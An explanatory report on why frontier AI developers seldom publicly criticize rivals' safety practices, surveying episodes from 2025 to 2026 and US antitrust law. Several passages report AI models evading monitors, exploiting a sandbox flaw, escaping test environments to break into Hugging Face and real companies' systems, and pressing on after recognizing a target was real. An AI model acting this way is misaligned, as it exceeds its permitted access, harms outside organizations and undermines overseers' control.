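# Why frontier AI developers rarely criticize rival labs' safety practices in public

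## What counts as one AI lab criticizing another's safety practices?

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They test their models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and publish long reports on the results, and their staff can judge such work better than most outsiders. Yet they seldom say in public that a particular competitor does this work badly. Possible reasons include the law, ignorance of other companies' internal practices, concern for reputation, and the friendships and job moves that connect the labs' staffs. Choosing among these reasons requires a clear idea of what counts as criticism of safety practices, because the same companies quarrel openly about other things.

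### The developers and their safety practices

There is no agreed list of frontier developers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

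The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology. It selects companies based on rankings of model quality, continued investment and region. The July 2026 edition covers nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

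Safety practices are what a developer does to find and reduce dangers from its models: testing, safeguards, monitoring, security, release decisions and disclosure. Before a release, for example, staff may try to get the model to plan a cyberattack, or run a controlled experiment to see how much it helps people with a harmful task. They may pay outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. They may monitor how the model behaves when the company's engineers use it, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it.

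The Future of Life Institute divides the subject into 37 indicators, which cover more than the definition above because its reviewers also grade military sales and lobbying on AI laws. Those are important, but a complaint about a rival's lobbying is about politics, and it needs to be kept separate from complaints about safety work to judge whether labs hold each other to account for that work.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

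Much of what the public knows about a lab's safety practices comes from the lab's own documents. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and their results.

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The typical framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, the company promises to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to restrict what users can get the model to do. Many companies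 also promise to halt the model's release or development if they cannot put these protections in place. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework covered release but not development, an omission that a competitor could have criticized.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a framework and a system card fit together. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release when a model reaches the "High" threshold, and even during development when it reaches "Critical". In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore encrypted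 its saved copies of the model, required an alignment test before internal use, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also paused internal work that did not yet comply.

System cards also contain bad news, so a rival can find a good deal to comment on without inside knowledge. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors under adversarial testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It also reported that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside.

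But the companies choose most of what goes into these documents, and outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic ran most of the tests for its card in-house. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in an earlier Anthropic card, because those results depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. It found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google. It also criticized Anthropic for disclosing declines in some safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

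In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

The commitments also change. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists five versions of Anthropic's framework from February 2026 onward. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

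Some of this disclosure is now required by law. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it, and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new frontier model. The summary can appear in a system card. The leading labs were already doing most of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state proposals that became law by June 2026 were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. California also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models, but the ban does not cover statements about other developers' models.

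### Who speaks, about what, and by what route

Rival criticism is a public statement by a developer, its executives or its current staff that a named or plainly identified competitor's safety practices are inadequate. A remark about "the company behind ChatGPT" would qualify because the target is clear, but "Some labs are cutting corners" is too vague. Three further distinctions matter, and two invented labs, Alder and Birch, can illustrate them.

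**The speaker.** Suppose Alder writes on its official blog, "Birch released its new model without testing whether it could help someone make a bioweapon." Alder has taken a position as a company, presumably after its lawyers read the draft. If Alder's chief executive says the same thing in an interview, most listeners will take it as the company's view. An Alder engineer who posts it from a personal account is also criticizing a rival, but speaks only for themselves, and even a hundred such posts would not show that Alder was willing to say it.

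A former Alder employee who now works at a university falls outside the definition because she no longer works for a competitor, though she may know as much as anyone. People who leave a lab may also be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticize it. The Future of Life Institute marked Meta down for actively enforcing one. If someone leaves Birch and joins Alder, her criticism of Birch counts as rival criticism, but it is harder to judge. Readers have reason to trust it because she worked there, and to discount it because her new employer gains from it.

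To count, a criticism must be about a safety practice. Saying that a lab shipped a model before its own safety team had finished testing it meets this test. Saying that the lab's advertisements misrepresent a rival's product is about marketing, and saying that its chief executive cannot be trusted is about character. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes quarrels between the two companies that were largely about other subjects, namely advertisements, revenue accounting and a dispute with the Pentagon. An accusation that a lab lied about its test results is about the lab's honesty, but it still counts because disclosing those results is a safety practice.

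Comparisons of test scores are another borderline case. Anthropic's system card includes scores for other developers' models, mostly taken from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards. A reader might conclude from a low score that a competitor's model is less safe. But publishing a low score is weaker than saying the competitor should have done better, and only the latter counts as criticism of a rival.

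Leaked remarks are poor evidence that labs criticize each other openly, but useful evidence of what people hold back. Suppose one lab's chief executive writes to staff that a rival's safeguards "would not stop a teenager," and a newspaper obtains the message. The public now knows what he thinks, but he did not choose to tell it. A *Wall Street Journal* account republished by To Vima illustrates how private and public criticism may differ. It reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies when talking to colleagues, while Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements attacked OpenAI without naming it.

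Some criticism probably never becomes public. OpenAI was working on AI safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). An engineer who objects to a competitor's methods in a private meeting may well do more good than one who objects in public. But regulators, investors and customers learn nothing from a private objection, so it does not count as rival criticism for the purposes of outside accountability.

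### A rivalry that began with a judgment on safety

Anthropic exists partly because its founders disapproved of OpenAI. Amodei, then a research executive at OpenAI, left in late 2020 with a group of colleagues to start Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke to their chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. To Vima's account, based on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders, confirms that safety was a reason for the split but adds long fights over power and credit. Anthropic has since built its brand on being the safer company, which implies that its competitors are less safe, whether or not it names them.

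### Four explanations and what each predicts

Labs' silence about their rivals' safety practices needs explaining because the evidence suggests that not all of those practices are good. Seven outside experts graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades rest mainly on public information that the Institute could not verify, so they may reflect visible gaps more than actual safety, but a competitor could still point to those gaps.

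One explanation is that antitrust, defamation or advertising law makes it risky for a company to comment on a competitor's safety. Another is that labs know too little about each other's internal work to say anything definite. Labs may also be protecting their reputations, because criticism can look self-serving, invite scrutiny of the critic or lower trust in the whole industry. People who have worked together, and may again, might also be reluctant to attack one another.

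If a legal bar were the main cause, labs should criticize xAI about as rarely as they criticize Google DeepMind, since a failing grade does not remove a company's legal protection. Defamation and advertising law should also apply in much the same way whatever the remark is about. Altman publicly called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "deceptive", according to the Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. An executive who will say that about a rival's advertisements, but nothing comparable about its testing, probably has a reason other than defamation or advertising law. Antitrust law could be that reason if it treats talk about safety differently from talk about advertisements, which is a question for lawyers.

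Lack of information predicts a different pattern, in which silence depends on the topic. Labs would say little about how well a rival protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this, and would speak more readily about a missing system card or an abandoned pledge, which anyone can see. They should also be as tentative in private as in public. If leaked messages contain confident judgments on a rival's safety work and the same people's published statements contain none, ignorance is not what is holding them back. (The private judgments could of course be confident and wrong.)

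Reputational caution should vary with the target. Criticizing a company that independent reviewers have already failed carries little risk, whereas a close competitor with a similar record can respond with the same criticism. Caution should also lead labs to avoid subjects on which they are vulnerable themselves, including broken promises to pause, given the retreats from pause pledges. One version of the explanation is harder to test. If labs fear that any accusation will damage trust in all of them, they will spare even the worst performer, as they would if the law barred criticism. A serious public accident might help distinguish the two explanations. The law would not change immediately, but trust would already have suffered, and the other labs would have a new reason to distance themselves from the company responsible. However, an accident also reveals information, so a burst of criticism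 afterward would fit the ignorance explanation as well.

If shared staff explains why labs hold back, labs that have exchanged many employees should go easier on each other than on companies with which they have few personal connections. But former colleagues can also become bitter enemies, as the history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. Unless the explanation specifies beforehand which relationships should lead to gentleness and which to hostility, it fits either outcome and explains very little.

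These causes can combine. A lawyer is more likely to cut a sentence about a competitor when the facts behind it are uncertain, and an executive is more likely to accept the cut when friends run the competitor. With only about nine companies to observe, the evidence will consist of individual episodes, each of which will often fit more than one explanation.

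## How rare is public criticism between labs?

Public hostility between labs is no longer rare. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic accused each other of dishonesty, and one of them later apologized. But most of the attacks were about advertising, politics or character. Only three of twelve prominent statements made between February 2025 and November 2026 were public criticisms of a named rival's safety practices. Two came from researchers writing about xAI, and Amodei made the third about the Chinese company DeepSeek. So as of late 2026, labs still seem to rarely criticize each other's safety work in public, especially when they are close rivals.

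### Two researchers on Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Around the same time, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologized. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had already signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Signatories agreed to disclose what their models could do and to be open about how they assessed the risks.

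Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to do safety research at OpenAI, began his criticism of Grok by explaining why he had hesitated. "I didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor," he wrote on X, adding that competition was not the point. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Barak criticized xAI for publishing no system card, which he said Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all do, and no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. He said the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that he could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training at all. Even DeepSeek's R1 model, he wrote, at least sometimes required a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. He also thought Grok's "companion mode"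 amplified the worst existing problems with users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results warranted more safeguards. He also noted that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question, an odd behavior that xAI had not documented.

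Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed. (The company did later publish a risk framework and its first model card, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong.)

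The exchange shows that criticism from a competitor's staff is more convincing when outsiders can verify it. Anyone could check that xAI had published no card, and nobody at xAI disputed it. But Marks had also written that other labs at least do something to assess safety before release and that "xAI does not". He couldn't have known that about xAI from outside, and Hendrycks could deny it.

Both men wrote as individuals. Barak's opening sentence shows that he regarded his employment at a competitor as a reason to keep quiet, even though his complaints were serious and easy to check. It does not show whether OpenAI discouraged such posts or whether he expected readers to suspect his motives.

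### Amodei on DeepSeek's test results

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a comparable criticism five months earlier in an interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. The interview was published in February 2025 as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. DeepSeek's R1 had just drawn worldwide attention, and Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to the company.

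Amodei began by calling DeepSeek's staff talented engineers. He then described tests that Anthropic runs to see whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He did not think current models were dangerous in this way, though he said models might become so later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risks seriously, and his first hope was that its engineers would come to work in the United States.

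Amodei's criticism of DeepSeek is the clearest case of a frontier lab's chief executive publicly faulting a named competitor's safeguards. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so Anthropic could run its own tests and lack of information was not much of an obstacle. But Amodei gave no scores, did not describe the questions and did not say how other models had done, so listeners had to take his word for how DeepSeek's model ranked.

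He also had an interest in the result, because he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold DeepSeek back. Chinese commentators noticed, and ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated several responses from the messaging platform WeChat, including one that warned against people who use AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". His interest doesn't make the test result wrong, but it gave readers a reason to doubt it that they would not have had if a university had run the test.

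Amodei was much vaguer about companies that had adopted voluntary safety frameworks. He said that there were "differences in the extent to which companies comply with them" and evidently had a view on the matter, but he chose not to name any company. Accusing one of failing to comply would have been more serious than the accusation against DeepSeek, because it would have meant that the company had broken a promise.

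### Advertisements and a leaked memo

The quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI became more open over the following winter. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei described a hypothetical person who "constitutionally wants to YOLO things or just likes big numbers" and so takes too much risk. (YOLO, "you only live once", is slang for acting recklessly.) The blogger Reece (2025) took this as a criticism of OpenAI, as many others probably did. But Amodei was describing temperament and did not mention any test or safeguard.

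In February 2026 Anthropic released four commercials, two of them for broadcast during the Super Bowl. Each opened with a single word, such as "Betrayal" or "Deception", and showed a person asking an actor playing a chatbot for personal advice and getting a sales pitch. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in a cheaper tier of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and Anthropic "authoritarian", and complained that the company "serves an expensive product to rich people".

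Neither company was discussing the other's tests or safeguards. Anthropic's commercials may have given some viewers the impression that a chatbot which slips advertisements into personal advice is unsafe for its users, and one could argue that it is.

The next episode did involve safeguards. In late February 2026 the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but included a "safety layer" intended to limit what the models would do. Amodei responded in a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, which The Information, a technology news site, obtained and published the following Wednesday.

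According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei wrote that safeguards of this kind were, in military use, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will review its output before someone acts on it, whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people concerned agreed to the data's use. Its refusals are also unreliable, he said, and users can often get around them by lying about where the data came from. He added that the Pentagon's rule requiring human involvement in firing weapons was only a policy, which the defense secretary could change on his own.

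This is a serious argument about whether a safeguard works, and it is more detailed than anything Amodei or Altman is known to have said in public about the other's safety practices. Some of it may not have applied to OpenAI. Amodei was scathing about a filter that the contractor Palantir had offered to both companies, but a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on defense projects.

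Much of the rest of the memo was about character and motive. Amodei described Altman's statements as "straight up lies" and "gaslighting", and accused him of trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had. He called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch".

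The insults drew much of the attention. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a backlash from people who had sympathized with Anthropic and who pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. The day after the leak, Amodei apologized "for the tone" of the memo. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". It is unclear whether he still stood by the 80 percent estimate.

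Altman replied publicly at an investor conference, saying that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon the democratic process because they dislike who is in power. He did not address the technical argument. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It's Bad For Society'* treated the remark as an attack on Anthropic. OpenAI did tighten the language of its contract, but two days before the memo leaked, after complaints from the public and its own staff. The company was not uniformly hostile to Anthropic; its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said it was trying to get the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic removed.

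In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman (2026) asked how much leaders who got along so badly could be expected to cooperate on safety. Outside accountability faces a further difficulty, because the public learned of a detailed objection to OpenAI's safeguards only through a leak, and the person who raised the objection then partly disowned it.

### From "fear-based marketing" to "I don't know"

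In April 2026 Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". The phrase suggests that a company exaggerates the dangers of AI to sell its products, which is nearly the opposite of saying it takes too few precautions.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI came closer to the subject in June, when he commented on Anthropic's governance, meaning who controls the company and how. Governance matters for safety because somebody has to decide whether a model is ready for release. But his remarks are a borderline case at best, because objecting to who makes that decision is different from saying that the company tested a model badly or released it too soon.

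By autumn the two companies were arguing about policy. In September Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). In October he pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He also saw a remaining gap between the companies on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). One can disagree with Anthropic about how fast the whole industry should move and still think that its safety team does excellent work.

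On November 18, the day before Anthropic expected its shares to begin trading, someone asked Sam Altman about Anthropic's safety practices on stage at the DealBook Summit. He answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He added that a race "in the fog of war" was a bad thing and that the moment called for more caution.

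When Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic is safe, his answer applied to OpenAI as well, and he did not call anything Anthropic does inadequate. Still, a headline with only the part about Anthropic sounds like an attack, and it cannot have pleased a company about to go public. It is also hard to believe that Altman knew nothing about Anthropic's safety, since he could have questioned or praised a specific point in its system cards or safety framework.

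### What rivals left unsaid

Some events gave AI developers an obvious opening to criticize a rival. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI had also released a model ahead of its system card. Both companies faced public scrutiny for this. The only known comment from a competitor's employee is an aside in Marks's posts about Grok 4, where he wrote that Google and OpenAI "have issues" but at least test their models and document the findings. Barak listed Google DeepMind among the companies that publish system cards. Both researchers mentioned Google mainly as an example of a company doing better than xAI. No official complaint from a rival is known, but this is weak evidence that rivals stayed silent, since a complaint may have gone unreported.

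The failures disclosed in the summer of 2026 are a better test because they were more serious and the companies described them in detail. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After reading OpenAI's disclosure, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found that models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, first in April.

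In these tests a model has to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a simulated computer network. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's data, and it kept going after recognizing that the system was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

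Anthropic's post is the closest thing in the record to an official comment on a close rival's safety failure. Anthropic wrote of OpenAI, "we commend them for publishing their report", then called its own incidents "quite different". It said that it had found them through a "proactive" review, and that OpenAI's models had used a novel flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and said its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

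Every item on this list favors Anthropic, and Anthropic presumably knew that readers could easily conclude that OpenAI's models had behaved worse. But Anthropic did not say in the post that OpenAI had built its test environment carelessly or monitored it badly, either of which would have been criticism of a safety practice. It only encouraged other labs to conduct similar reviews. The word "proactive" was also generous, given that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review.

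The pointed remarks came from outside the labs. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Eriksen of the firm Aikido Security, who welcomed Anthropic's openness but found it concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026).

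In August, OpenAI published a technical account of the breach, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and staff had traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents had also gained access to other companies' systems. The decision to let the test continue gave competitors something specific to criticize, but no rival lab is known to have done so. Anthropic was in a weak position to criticize it, since its own models had broken into a company in April and it had not noticed until July.

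### The episodes compared

Arranged by speaker, the episodes look like this:

| Speaker and date | Target | Subject | Channel | Response | About a safety practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boaz Barak, OpenAI researcher, July 2025 | xAI | No system card, weak safeguards | Post on X | xAI adviser denied that it had done no testing | Yes |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic researcher, July 2025 | xAI | No record of safety tests | Posts on X | Same denial | Yes |
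| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic | Governance | Public remarks | None known | Borderline |
| Dario Amodei, February 2025 | DeepSeek | No blocks on bioweapons information | Podcast interview | Chinese commentators alleged a political motive | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, December 2025 | OpenAI, not named | Appetite for risk | Conference interview | None known | No |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | OpenAI | Pentagon safeguards, Altman's honesty | Leaked memo | Backlash, then an apology for its tone | Partly, but not meant for the public |
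| Sam Altman and Kate Rouch, February 2026 | Anthropic | Honesty of its commercials, control | Posts on X | None known | No |
| Sam Altman, March 2026 | Anthropic, indirectly | Respect for democratic process | Investor conference | None known | No |
| Sam Altman, April 2026 | Anthropic | "Fear-based marketing" | Public remarks | None known | No |
| Sam Altman, November 2026 | Anthropic | Whether its development is safe | Conference interview | None known | Asked about it, but gave no verdict |
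| Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, not named | Advertisements in chatbots | Television commercials | Altman called them dishonest | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI | How the two companies' incidents differed | Company website | None known | By implication only |

Detailed public criticism of safety work comes mostly from individuals, but only in two cases out of three. Barak and Marks pointed to specific omissions that readers could verify. Amodei's criticism of DeepSeek was just as blunt but gave readers less to check. Neither of the two company statements includes a claim that a named rival's safety practices are inadequate. If a company has made such a claim, it has attracted much less notice than the commercials did.

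All three clear cases also concern xAI or DeepSeek. Labs may be more willing to criticize companies outside their own circle, but these two also did more that was open to criticism. Publishing no system card is worse than publishing one late, as Marks himself said, and a model with no blocks on bioweapons information is easy to criticize. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which Google or OpenAI did something as bad as xAI did and competitors didn't criticize it. The breach of Hugging Face comes closest. In some ways it was more serious than a missing document, and Anthropic's official response began with praise. But OpenAI had disclosed its failure, and a lab that wants others to be open about accidents has good reason not to punish the first lab to disclose one.

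Executives quarrel about motives more than practices. Of the seven statements by executives in the table, only Amodei's on DeepSeek is mainly about safeguards. The leaked memo is the most informative of the rest because it attacks both motives and practices. It shows that at least one chief executive held a confident and technically specific view of a close rival's safeguards, so the lack of an opinion doesn't fully explain his public restraint. His later apology makes it harder to tell how much of that confidence would have remained if he had revised the memo.

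Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of criticism between labs. A list of known cases is no substitute, because reporters are more likely to notice a feud between two famous executives than a researcher's critical post about a competitor's system card. All twelve statements came from people at OpenAI and Anthropic or from Anthropic itself, which may reflect press coverage as much as the other labs' behavior. The most obvious omission is Musk, who runs xAI and often attacks OpenAI in public. Some of his posts may well qualify as criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and including them would probably weaken the claim that such criticism falls mostly on outsiders.

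The list also doesn't show how many lapses competitors could have criticized. Three criticisms in 22 months would be very few if they had seen a hundred serious lapses, but a good many if they had seen five. To measure the rate, researchers would need to list the lapses, such as late system cards, broken commitments and accidents during testing, and then search for what every other lab and its staff said about each one in the following weeks. Without that, they can't tell whether labs became more or less willing to criticize each other's safety work between 2025 and 2026, even though the insults became more frequent.

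## Do antitrust and other laws stop a lab from criticizing a rival?

US antitrust law does not stop a lab from saying, on its own initiative, that a competitor tests its models badly. The law mainly targets agreements between competitors, so labs that agreed to keep quiet about each other's safety would run a greater antitrust risk than a lab that spoke up. Laws on false advertising, defamation and stock offerings can apply to a company that speaks alone. They give its lawyers good reasons to edit a criticism, but rarely a reason to suppress one that is true and well documented.

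### A lab that speaks for itself

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how courts apply it. A court first looks for an agreement between at least two independent parties. If it finds none, the Section 1 claim fails. If it finds one, it asks whether the agreement restrains trade, for example by limiting what someone can sell.

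The court must also choose a standard. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", meaning the court will not consider the reasons for them. It judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

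Suppose that Alder, one of the invented labs from earlier, announces without consulting any other lab that Birch released a model without adequate tests for bioweapons risks. There is no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. This is true even if several Alder employees worked on the announcement, because courts generally treat a company and its staff as one party. Alder may be hoping to take Birch's customers, which is normal for a competitor.

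The leading statement of this view is Judge Easterbrook's opinion in *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989). In 1980 the Academy issued a press release calling radial keratotomy, an operation for nearsightedness, "experimental" and urging caution until researchers knew more. Eight eye surgeons sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a jury found for the Academy. On appeal, Easterbrook wrote that the case should never have gone to trial. "Warfare among suppliers and their different products is competition," he wrote, and antitrust law does "not compel your competitor to praise your product". If the Academy was wrong, he said, the remedy was "more speech". He also saw no connection between the Sherman Act and the plaintiffs' complaint that the Academy's president had called one of them "impudent and idiotic".

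Section 2 of the Act does cover companies acting alone, but only those that have monopoly power or are close to getting it. Even then, courts doubt that criticizing a rival does much damage to competition. The federal appeals court for California, where several leading labs are based, presumes that a false statement about a rival has little effect on competition. To overcome the presumption, the rival must show, among other things, that the statement was clearly false, that it was repeated over a long period and that a rebuttal would not have undone the harm.

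### Two labs that act together

Suppose Alder and a third lab, Cedar, publish a joint statement calling Birch's tests inadequate. They have agreed, at least on the wording, but *Schachar* suggests that this alone does not violate antitrust law. The Academy was also a group of competitors, with more than 9,400 members, and it won because it had only spoken. As Easterbrook put it, "There can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The Academy had not disciplined members who performed the operation, asked hospitals to forbid it or persuaded insurers to stop paying for it. One plaintiff performed 1,181 of these operations in 1982 and 1,314 the next year.

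The precedent fits AI imperfectly. Easterbrook relied partly on the fact that thousands of doctors offered eye care, so no single one could reduce the supply. There are about nine frontier developers, and a joint statement by two of the largest could hurt a smaller one badly. A court might look harder at what else the two had agreed. The decision also binds federal courts in only three Midwestern states, although it drew on a similar ruling by another appeals court about a trade association's seal of approval. A cautious lawyer would tell Alder and Cedar to write separate statements.

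The risk grows sharply if they agree to withhold business. Say that both sell coding tools that let customers choose Birch's model, and they agree to remove it until Birch improves its tests. Either could lawfully remove it alone, but agreeing to do so together is a group boycott, and a sincere concern for safety might not protect them from liability.

The Seventh Circuit decided a comparable case, *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, in 1990, a year after *Schachar*. The medical association had condemned chiropractic as unscientific and had also used its ethics rules to discourage doctors from working with chiropractors. The court upheld a finding that this was an illegal boycott. The association argued that it was protecting patients, but it had not shown that a milder approach, such as educating the public, would have failed. On that reasoning, a group can lawfully criticize a practice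 in public instead of organizing a boycott.

Courts have been even less receptive to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points to a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. No court has yet accepted that argument.

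Competitors can also shut a rival out through a technical standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) concerned Hydrolevel, a small company that sold a boiler safety device and had won a customer from a larger competitor, McDonnell & Miller. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the subcommittee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and his company's sales staff used the unfavorable answer to discourage customers. The code was advisory, but many state and local laws incorporated it. The Court held the society liable, and the case settled for $4.75 million after a retrial over damages.

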